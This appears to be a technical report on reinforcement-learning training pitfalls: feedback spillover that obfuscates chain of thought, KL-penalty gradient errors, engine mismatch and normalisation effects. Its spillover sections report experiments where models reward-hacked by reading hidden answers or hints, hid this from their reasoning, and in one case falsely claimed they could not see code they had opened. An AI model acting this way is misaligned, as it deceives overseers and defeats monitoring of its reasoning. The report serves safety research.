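Suppose the developers have fixed the software and the grader receives only the final output. Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the output. The model writes $c$ first and then $y$, so the log-probability of the whole response splits in two:

$$\log\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

The developers reward success with $R(y)$ and subtract a penalty $P(y)$ for something they don't want to see in the output. Substituting this into the policy gradient, the penalty contributes

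$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[P(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

The penalty depends only on $y$, but it multiplies the gradients for both the reasoning and the output. Each gradient term produces its own form of feedback spillover.

**Conditional spillover** comes from the term with $\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)$. Averaging over the outputs that could follow a given chain of thought turns this term into

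$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar P(c)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\big],\qquad \bar P(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y)\mid x,c\big]$$

where $b$ is the average penalty, used as a baseline. Training makes a chain of thought less likely if the outputs that follow it attract more than the average penalty. The term would vanish if every chain of thought led to the same expected penalty. But the output draws on the reasoning through attention, so this will rarely be true.

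For example, imagine a model that solves a task by reading the answer from a file it should not use. Half its chains of thought mention the file. After such a mention, the output also mentions the file 60% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. Each mention in the output costs one point, so the average penalty is 0.35. A chain of thought that mentions the file has an expected penalty of 0.60, which is 0.25 worse than average, and one that doesn't is 0.25 better. If $p$ is the share of chains of thought that mention the file, the expected penalty is

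$$0.6\,p+0.1\,(1-p)=0.1+0.5\,p$$

Training can therefore reduce the average penalty from 0.35 to 0.10 just by removing the file from the reasoning, even though the grader never sees the reasoning. The model still reads the file, and the way it turns reasoning into output need not change.

**Parametric spillover** comes from the term with $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$. This term is aimed at the output, but it changes the shared weights $\theta$. After one small update with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of some other chain of thought $c'$, written for a prompt $x'$, changes by approximately

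$$-\,\eta\,P(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

The dot product is positive when weight changes that make $y$ more likely also make $c'$ more likely, as one would expect when the two texts share phrases. Penalising $y$ then makes $c'$ less likely too. Unlike conditional spillover, this can happen even when the chain of thought has no influence on the output.

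The simplest case is a penalty on one word. If training lowers the weights that produce the vocabulary score for "detector", the word becomes less likely everywhere, including in the reasoning. Korbak raised this possibility in a comment on the first experiments, but noted that such a simple change would not be enough for more complicated kinds of obfuscation.

Neither form is a coding error. The policy gradient correctly computes what the developers specified, which was how to raise the average reward by any available change to the weights. An attention mask can't help either, because the reasoning is useful only if the output can attend to it.

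### The first experiments

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, gave the effect its name. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles with the basic policy gradient. In one puzzle the model learns which objects activate a detector and has to predict whether a new object will. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty each time the output contained the word "detector". Use of the word fell in the chain of thought as well, in some runs to zero.

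The first set-up suppressed a harmless word, so it showed the mechanism but involved no deception. In a second set-up, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit its answer to a checking program. The program stored the correct answer in a variable called GROUND_TRUTH, but the researchers added a random number to it, so an honest solution always failed. To earn the reward, the model had to open the program's file and read the stored answer, or alter the program. When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost disappeared from the chain of thought, but the model kept reading the variable and its task performance did not fall.

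The researchers then replaced the banned phrase with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which penalised any explanation that mentioned reading the checking code. The judge received the output with the commands removed. After training, the model often opened the file and claimed in the same turn that it could not see the code. The researchers also applied the judge to the chain of thought, only as a measurement, and the penalty it would have given was also lower.

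Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied with several caveats. The hack was easy and needed little or no reasoning. There was only one task, so the model could learn tricks specific to it. The researchers had sabotaged the task so that only hacking earned a reward, and had designed the penalty to cause obfuscation by hiding the commands from the judge. The size of the effect did not alarm Shah either. The judge's penalty on the chain of thought fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13, while the pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. This could mean that rewards which encourage obfuscation reduce performance, or that the safety penalty had reduced some of the bad behaviour. Shah added that it would be good news overall if the researchers had needed many attempts to produce the effect.

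lukemarks accepted the caveats but answered the last point directly. The banned words were the first ones the team tried, and the judge needed only a few versions of its prompt. The lower pass rate may have reflected short training. The runs with the judge had lasted 10,000 episodes, with an average pass rate of 82.6%. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the pass rate reached 87% and the judge's penalty on the chain of thought fell to 0.05. So the obfuscation grew while performance recovered. This is one run, but it weakens the idea that obfuscation must cost performance. Shah's objections about the artificial task still stand.

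### Three environments

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), Drori and colleagues derived the two forms of spillover from the policy gradient and tested them in three environments, averaging the results over ten runs per condition. In each environment, they penalised something in the output and measured the same thing in the chain of thought, but did not train on the chain-of-thought measurement.

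| Environment | Model | Penalised in the output | Chain of thought after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a checking program | Qwen3-8B | the word "verifier", or, in other runs, any talk of reading the checking code | mentions reading the solution less often, though the model nearly always submits the correct answer |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen-14B | the fully expanded derivative | no longer contains the expanded derivative |
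| Questions with a hint | Qwen3-4B | mentioning the hint | mentions the hint much less often, though the model still uses it |

The hint environment is the clearest case. Drori and colleagues chose the "correct" answer at random and gave it away in a hint, such as a remark that a professor had given that answer. The model could not do well without the hint, so if it succeeded reliably, it must have used the hint, whatever reasoning it wrote. The puzzle is similar because the model could find the randomised answer only in the checking program.

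In the polynomial task, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8. It could first write out the expanded derivative, or it could use the product rule, which avoids that step. The prompt contained worked examples of the product rule, but without training the model did not follow them. With the penalty on the output, the expanded derivative disappeared from both the output and the reasoning. A reader objected that if the unwanted behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, the model has stopped doing it rather than hidden it. The team agreed, and now presents the task as a case in which a penalty on the output greatly changed the reasoning, but not as one of obfuscation.

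The team also cautions that in these experiments the model either left out reasoning that it did not need to write down or wrote reasoning that contradicted what it did. Earlier work had found little obfuscation when the task was so hard that the model needed the chain of thought to solve it. The two findings are compatible, because reading a number from a file takes one step, and a model can leave that step out of its reasoning without doing worse at the task.

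### Separate models and separate rewards

Each form of spillover has its own remedy. Parametric spillover depends on shared weights, so Drori and colleagues used one model to write the chain of thought and another to write the output. They call this arrangement mind and face, and it follows an earlier proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. With weights $\phi$ for the mind and $\psi$ for the face, the two updates are

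$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-P)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(c\mid x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[(R-P)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

With separate models, updating the face no longer changes the weights that write the reasoning. But the penalty still appears in the mind's update, so conditional spillover remains. This may help explain the unreliable results in the first experiments, which used separate models as the only remedy. In the file-reading task, separate models brought the phrase "ground truth" back into the chain of thought in only five of ten runs.

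The remedy for conditional spillover, reward targeting, removes the penalty from the update for the reasoning tokens. With a single model, the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+(R-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

In code, reward targeting gives the reasoning tokens one advantage and the output tokens another. In the earlier example, the average penalty is 0.35, so if the model succeeds half the time, the average total reward is 0.15. A response that succeeds but mentions the file in both its reasoning and its output gets a total reward of 0. Ordinary training therefore gives every token an advantage of −0.15, which discourages the candid reasoning. With reward targeting, the output tokens still get −0.15, but the reasoning tokens get 0.5 because only the task reward counts for them.

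The shared weights still allow parametric spillover, so the team also combined the remedies. In the puzzle environment, this eliminated the spillover and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial task, it brought most of the expanded derivatives back into the reasoning, with the same training reward.

In the hint environment, combining the two remedies brought mentions of the hint back to the level of a run without the penalty, but the training reward fell close to zero. Either remedy alone also preserved the mentions and lowered the reward. Since the training reward is the sum of the task reward and the penalty, a low value could mean that the model answered wrongly or that it kept mentioning the hint in its output. In either case, the developers would not have got the behaviour they were training for.

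Korbak suggested another approach, which is to give the model separate vocabularies for reasoning and output. A change to the score of an output word would then not directly affect the matching word in the reasoning. This would block the simplest way for training on the output to change the reasoning through shared parameters, but the two would still share the layers below the vocabulary.

### Spillover in large models

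All the controlled experiments on spillover used Qwen models of at most 14 billion parameters. Korbak expected the effect to shrink in larger models and in models with more reasoning training, presumably because they separate reasoning from output more clearly. It is still unclear from the experiments whether it does.

Anthropic says some spillover can be expected in production because Mythos Preview occasionally writes text that resembles its chain of thought in the part of the response that users read. Rewards on that part then act on reasoning-like text, which Anthropic thinks may make the real chain of thought more user-friendly and less likely to reveal secrets. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this weak separation matters more than the accidental grading. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because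 training has in effect optimised the chain of thought, mostly by routes other than the known faults. Reward targeting would not fully solve such a problem, because it relies on a clear boundary between the reasoning and the output.

Redwood takes a similar view in its review of the OpenAI case. Either spillover or training on text from earlier models could plausibly have affected the models more than the 1.5% of trajectories with the faulty grader did. Redwood therefore warns against focusing too much on accidental grading.

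A fault in one training run could affect later models if they train on text from earlier ones. Anthropic begins Mythos Preview's training in reasoning with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier models, going back to some that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. It also reports that better base models and some changes in architecture let models do more reasoning without writing anything. OpenAI regards measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

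It may be possible to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a given prompt is

$$I(C;Y\mid x)=H(Y\mid x)-H(Y\mid x,C)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the reward is high when reading the reasoning $C$ makes the output $Y$ much easier to predict. The method uses no monitor or labels, so it avoids teaching the model what a particular monitor looks for. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning they had made less monitorable: one by compressing the chain of thought, one by training against a monitor, and one by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

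This stage deliberately rewards the reasoning, which the companies were trying to avoid. It rewards reasoning that predicts the output, which is a narrower target than honesty. In the hint environment, a model could write a false derivation of the hinted answer, and that would predict the output just as well as admitting it had copied the hint.

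## Policy-update terms that compute something other than their formula

Once each token has an advantage, the training code turns the advantages into an update. Most versions include the KL penalty and an importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Both formulas are sound, but the KL penalty can fail because the software that computes gradients doesn't account for how the weights affect which responses the model writes. The importance ratio can fail because two different programs compute the two probabilities.

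### Three estimates of one divergence

The KL penalty discourages a high value of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $y$ a response. An exact value would require a sum over every possible response, so the code estimates it from responses the model has just written. With $s$ for the log-ratio inside the brackets, the three common estimators are

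$$K_1=s,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12 s^2,\qquad K_3=s+e^{-s}-1$$

$K_1$ is right on average but noisy. $K_3$ adds a term to $K_1$ that averages zero and cancels much of the noise. $K_2$ is also less noisy than $K_1$, but its average is slightly wrong unless the two models are close. Any of the three works for charting how far the model has drifted.

The trouble starts when a developer adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. A change in the weights alters the log-ratio of each response, and it also alters how often the model writes that response. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

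$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[K]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla K]+\mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as constants, so it computes only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla K]$. For the three estimators, this comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla K_1]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla K_2]=\mathbb{E}[s\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

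$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla K_3]=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-e^{-s})\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The $K_1$ gradient vanishes because probabilities always add up to one. A $K_1$ loss therefore adds noise to the update but no penalty on average. $K_2$, the only estimator with the wrong average value, has the right gradient. $K_3$ gives the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped, which is a different quantity. (Some researchers call the swapped version "forward" and others "reverse", so the order of the two models is a safer guide than the name.)

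Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that the penalty from $K_3$ is unintended and comes entirely from $e^{-s}-1$, an optional term meant only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number $\lambda$ keeps the estimate right on average, but the gradient becomes $\lambda$ times the swapped one.

### A model with two possible responses

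Suppose a model can write only A or B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives A a probability of 0.8. A single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of A, with $\pi(A)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. In the trained model, the derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to $\theta$ is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| | Sample is A (80%) | Sample is B (20%) | Average | Correct average |
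|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$, value | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| $K_2$, value | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| $K_3$, value | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| $K_1$, gradient | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 | 0.222 |
| $K_2$, gradient | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| $K_3$, gradient | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

A positive gradient makes the optimiser lower $\theta$, which moves the model back towards the reference. $K_3$ does this too, with somewhat more force than intended. The size of the error depends on where the two models are:

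| Trained model's probability of A | Reference model's probability of A | Intended gradient | $K_3$ gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.490 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | −1.149 | −0.490 |

When the models are close, the two gradients agree. In the third row, the $K_3$ gradient is about eleven times too strong, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of samples that are B, each of which contributes 48.5. Most small batches would contain no B and so would have almost no penalty. In the last row, where a KL penalty is most needed, the trained model writes B half the time although the reference model almost never does, and the $K_3$ gradient is less than half as strong as intended.

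The errors also change the policy that training converges to. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the intended optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Under $K_3$ it is $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(c-r)$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy picks A and B equally often, A earns 1 point, B earns nothing and $\beta$ is 0.25. The optimal policy then picks A 98% of the time under the intended penalty and 89% of the time under $K_3$. With $K_1$ there is no penalty, so the probability of A goes to 100%.

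### Moving the penalty into the reward

Developers can also subtract the estimate $K$ from the reward without differentiating it. The policy gradient then supplies $\mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$, the term that automatic differentiation left out. For $K_1$ this is the complete gradient, because the other term is zero. Ziegler and colleagues put the log-ratio in the reward this way in their 2019 formula.

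For $K_3$, the average in the example is −0.078, so the penalty has the wrong sign and pushes the model further from the reference. This happens because $K_3$ is larger for B (0.584) than for A (0.095), and penalizing B discourages the response that the model already writes too rarely. Using $K_3$ in both places gives $0.300-0.078=0.222$, which is correct.

The penalty's placement also matters when a response has many tokens. Code that puts the penalty in the loss usually differentiates each token's log-ratio separately. This leaves out the effect of an early token that leads the model into text where it differs more from the reference model, so even $K_2$ gives only part of the gradient for a whole response. A penalty in the reward can supply the rest, because each token's update then includes the penalties on later tokens.

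### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. When they trained it only to minimise the divergence, the $K_1$ loss increased the divergence, probably because the noise moved the weights at random. The $K_3$ loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient did.

Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. At every penalty strength, the $K_1$ loss gave the least reward for a given amount of drift from the reference model. $K_3$ and the correct gradient performed about equally well, and Tang and Munos suggest this is because the model stayed close to the reference. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which it starts far from. There, $K_3$ made little progress in reducing the intended divergence, while the correct token-level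 gradient did reduce it, and a gradient for the whole response reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with $K_1$ or $K_3$ in either position, at four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator and position | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in reward | intended | stable |
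| $K_1$ in loss | zero | unstable in some runs |
| $K_3$ in reward | intended minus swapped | partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in loss | swapped, token by token | stable |

The stable runs with $K_1$ in the loss performed much like runs without a penalty, as the derivation predicts. $K_3$ in the reward failed at every penalty strength.

Shah and colleagues also found that $K_1$ in the reward beat $K_3$ in the loss. At the weakest penalty, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Based on these results, they recommend the correct gradient as the default.

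However, the same $\beta$ need not produce the same strength of penalty with both estimators, and weaker penalties gave higher scores in both configurations. By one measure, $K_3$ in the loss kept Qwen closer to the reference model, so part of the gap could come from the penalty being stronger rather than wrong. Shah and colleagues say that their measurements of drift and entropy don't directly explain the difference. Training with no penalty worked best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, so a setting that scores well doesn't necessarily keep a model near its reference.

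### What the software does now

GRPO, a widely used DeepSeek algorithm that computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt and has no value function, popularised $K_3$ in the loss. Tang and Munos consider GRPO's penalty a bug that might affect software including Hugging Face's TRL and Open Instruct. They note that other researchers had described the same swapped divergence as a design choice. It may even be preferable for a developer who wants a model to keep covering everything the reference model does, but it is a silent mismatch for one who believes the code minimises the formula in the paper.

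DeepSeek has since changed its own version. The report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $K_3$ by the importance ratio before differentiating:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,K_3$$

The ratio also depends on the model's weights, so differentiating the product restores the missing term, at least token by token. DeepSeek said it added the ratio for stability. When a sampled token is much less likely under the current model than under the reference, plain $K_3$ gives that token a very large weight, like the 48.5 above, and the resulting noise can build up over many updates. DeepSeek also found that some subjects, such as mathematics, can do better with a weak penalty or none.

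*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes an estimator that reports the value of $K_3$ but has the gradient of $K_2$:

$$K_{3+}=K_2-\mathrm{sg}(K_2)+\mathrm{sg}(K_3)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the same stop-gradient as in gradient routing. The correction holds only for responses from the current model. With responses from earlier versions of the model, the $K_2$ gradient is biased too. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three gradients as Tang and Munos.

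Most libraries let the user choose the KL estimator and, separately, whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss. Shah and colleagues list the settings that, as of December 2025, put $K_1$ in the reward. In verl and SkyRL, the user must select the estimator and separately turn on the penalty in the reward. In OpenRLHF, the user selects $K_1$ and leaves the KL loss option off. Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss. A user who switches from $K_1$ to the less noisy $K_3$ but keeps the penalty in the reward would therefore get the configuration that collapsed.

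Whether a differentiated $K_1$ is a working penalty or pure noise depends on where the samples came from. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, also derives the gradients for samples from a fixed distribution. The derivative is then complete, and $K_1$ with its sign reversed gives the correct gradient of the swapped divergence. StableReinforce, from Thinking Machines Lab, uses $K_1$ in this way to keep the trained model close to the one that generated the samples.

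Amos also shows that rounding can erase a correct penalty. When the log-ratio is $10^{-8}$, the usual code for $K_3$ in 32-bit floating point returns exactly zero for both the value and the gradient. This can happen at the start of training, when the model and its reference are nearly identical. The lost penalty is tiny at that point, and Amos did not measure whether the error affects training.

### A ratio with two sources

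Responses are expensive to generate, so developers often split a large batch into several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio corrects for this:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The update weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one, so a token that has become twice as likely counts twice as much. PPO and GRPO also clip this ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, to stop a single batch from changing the model too much. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so every ratio should be one.

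This assumes that the same function produced both probabilities. In most systems, a fast inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang writes the responses, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and may use different precision. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors accumulate from layer to layer. The true ratio therefore has two parts, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, treat separately:

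$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}}$$

If the training engine recomputes the old probabilities, the ratio includes the factor for the weight update but omits the factor for the difference between the sampling and training engines. Before the first update, the training engine is comparing its output with itself, so the logged ratios are exactly one and don't show how much the two engines' probabilities differ.

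Lambert describes a simpler bug with similar symptoms, in which the code uses stored probabilities instead of current ones. The ratio then stays near one and clipping never starts. A ratio of one is also correct when developers make only one update per batch, so the value alone isn't evidence of a bug.

### How the mismatch biases an update

Suppose again that the model can write only A or B, which are equally good and both have an advantage of 1. The training engine gives A a probability of 0.5, so the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the samples followed the same probabilities, the average update would be zero. The same identity makes the $K_1$ loss useless, but here it helps by stopping a constant advantage from changing the model.

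Now suppose the inference engine gives A a probability of 0.6. The average becomes $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times0.5=0.1$, and training makes A more likely although A is no better than B.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this general pattern drift. Drift pulls the trained model towards the inference engine's version of it where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes the two apart where it is negative. GRPO makes the average advantage zero for each prompt, but drift still occurs within a response, because the expected advantage is still positive for text on the way to a correct answer and negative for text after a mistake.

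Methods that use no importance ratio have the same problem. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) notes that the mismatch exists before anyone chooses an algorithm.

### Measured differences between engines

Yao, Liu and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in August 2025. In their tests with Qwen2.5-32B, vLLM and FSDP assigned clearly different probabilities to the same tokens. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0.

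Part of the gap arose because vLLM at the time could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling. One common adjustment is top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.45 is sampled with probability 0.5, so a ratio based on 0.45 is wrong even if both engines compute perfectly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* handles this by recording which tokens the sampler discarded and discarding the same ones in training.

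Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of error. Each of their layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, which affects every later layer.

Yu and colleagues compared the two engines' raw scores on an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model. On the ordinary model, the differences were small and bounded, as rounding would produce. On the mixture-of-experts model, most differences were equally small, but a few were very large. These large differences became more common as the engines chose different experts at more layers.

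They express the effect on the ratio as

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token, $k$ is the ratio between the engines and $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds. Suppose the engines' odds differ by a factor of ten. If $p$ is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.09. If $p$ is 0.1, it is 9.1. The same disagreement therefore matters far more for tokens the model was unsure about. The extremes also make an exact correction impractical. In one trained model, the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ was about 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million, so a few tokens could dominate an update.

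### Correcting the ratio or removing the difference

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability in the training engine to its probability in the inference engine, up to a fixed cap. By 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after they first published the idea, verl, OpenRLHF, SkyRL and other libraries had added it. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS stabilises training even when the inference engine uses heavily compressed weights.

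Other methods change which tokens count. IcePop ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, and KPop ignores those where a divergence between the two probabilities is too large. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one average for the response:

$$\bar w=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log w_t\Big)$$

In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token whose probability differs by a factor of 40 changes this average by only 0.4%. This prevents one bad token from dominating the average, but it also leaves the error at that token uncorrected.

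Another approach is to make the engines agree. Qi and colleagues proposed replacing bfloat16, the usual 16-bit number format, with float16 in both engines. Float16 covers a narrower range of values, but its rounding steps are eight times finer. For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues proposed routing replay, which records the experts chosen during sampling and reuses them in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls a method of this kind crucial for stable training, and DeepSeek has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324.

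Yu and colleagues compared most of these remedies, though not routing replay, on three mixture-of-experts models. They also tested their own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which caps the ratio at $1+2.3\,(1-p)$ for most tokens. The cap is 1.02 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 3.07 for one with 0.1. All the models trained on school-level word problems, and the figures are average scores on five mathematics tests over three runs:

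| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| Float16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The uncorrected runs all improved on the starting model, so a team that ran only this version probably wouldn't have noticed a problem. CIS came first on each model, but its lead over the next best method was under one point, and scores often varied by about half a point between runs. The order of the other methods changed from model to model, with GSPO coming second on the largest model and making no improvement on the smallest.

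In every comparison, float16 scored within 0.3 points of no correction. All three models have routers, and finer rounding can't guarantee that two routers pick the same expert, so this result doesn't refute Qi and colleagues. It does suggest that changing the rounding is the wrong fix for models with routers. Yu and colleagues regard CIS as a complement to float16 and routing replay, because it handles whatever difference remains after them.

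A poor correction can do far more damage than the mismatch. The smallest model's average score fell to 8.9 when Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap in TIS from 2 to 1.13, and to 6.0 when they added a lower limit to the ratio in CIS. Both changes left the model much worse than before training, although they look like extra caution.

### Old weights as well as different arithmetic

Many systems let the inference engine keep generating text with old weights while the training engine computes new ones. Li and colleagues argue that the resulting error needs a different remedy from the numerical difference between the engines, because the numerical difference stays roughly constant during training while the error from old weights grows with every update. This error also biases the next update, which can make the error grow faster.

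They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. One inference engine used weights compressed to 8 bits. Another kept the initial weights throughout. The model started at 8.2% accuracy and reached 46.5% with matching engines:

| Correction | Compressed weights | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
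| TIS with score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the average that should have been zero, which is 0.1 in the example above. It removed the damage caused by compressed weights but did much less to reduce the damage caused by old ones.

The result for PPO contradicts earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin, where PPO handled old weights but failed with compressed ones. Li and colleagues trace the difference to the denominator of the ratio. Their version of PPO compared the current model with the training engine's model just before each batch, not with the old weights that had generated the responses. Every batch therefore began with ratios of one, and clipping could not respond to the growing gap between the current model and the old weights. Two runs that both use "PPO clipping" can thus behave in opposite ways if their code divides by different stored probabilities.

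Li and colleagues combined centering, clipping against the sampler's own weights, and a rule that refreshes those weights when the ratios become too uneven. On Qwen3-0.6B with old weights, this combination reached 31.7%, about the same as TIS with centering. On Qwen3-1.7B, refreshing the weights prevented collapses that occurred with the token-level corrections. The models are small and the runs short, so it is uncertain how well these results carry over to large systems. A KL divergence measured on the inference engine's own responses did not reveal the collapses, because a sampler with old weights keeps generating text as the model did before it collapsed.

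## Penalties and activation losses that rescaling defeats

Some objectives act on a model's weights or internal vectors instead of its output. They usually measure size as a proxy for influence on what the model does. In a language model, shrinking a weight or vector often doesn't reduce its influence, because normalisation layers rescale each vector before the next step uses it.

### What normalisation removes

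Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector $x$ by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{rms}(x)=\sqrt{\epsilon+\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, $\gamma$ holds a learned gain for each entry, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, an older method, also first subtracts the average of the entries.

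If $\epsilon$ is negligible, multiplying $x$ by a positive number leaves the normalised output unchanged. With gains of 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying all the weights of a matrix by the same positive number also has no effect on the normalised output if the matrix's output goes directly into the normalisation.

The gradient does change. If $f(\alpha x)=f(x)$, the chain rule gives

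$$\nabla f(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla f(x)$$

so shrinking a vector tenfold makes its gradient ten times larger. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, describe the size of the residual stream as close to free in the forward computation but consequential in the backward one.

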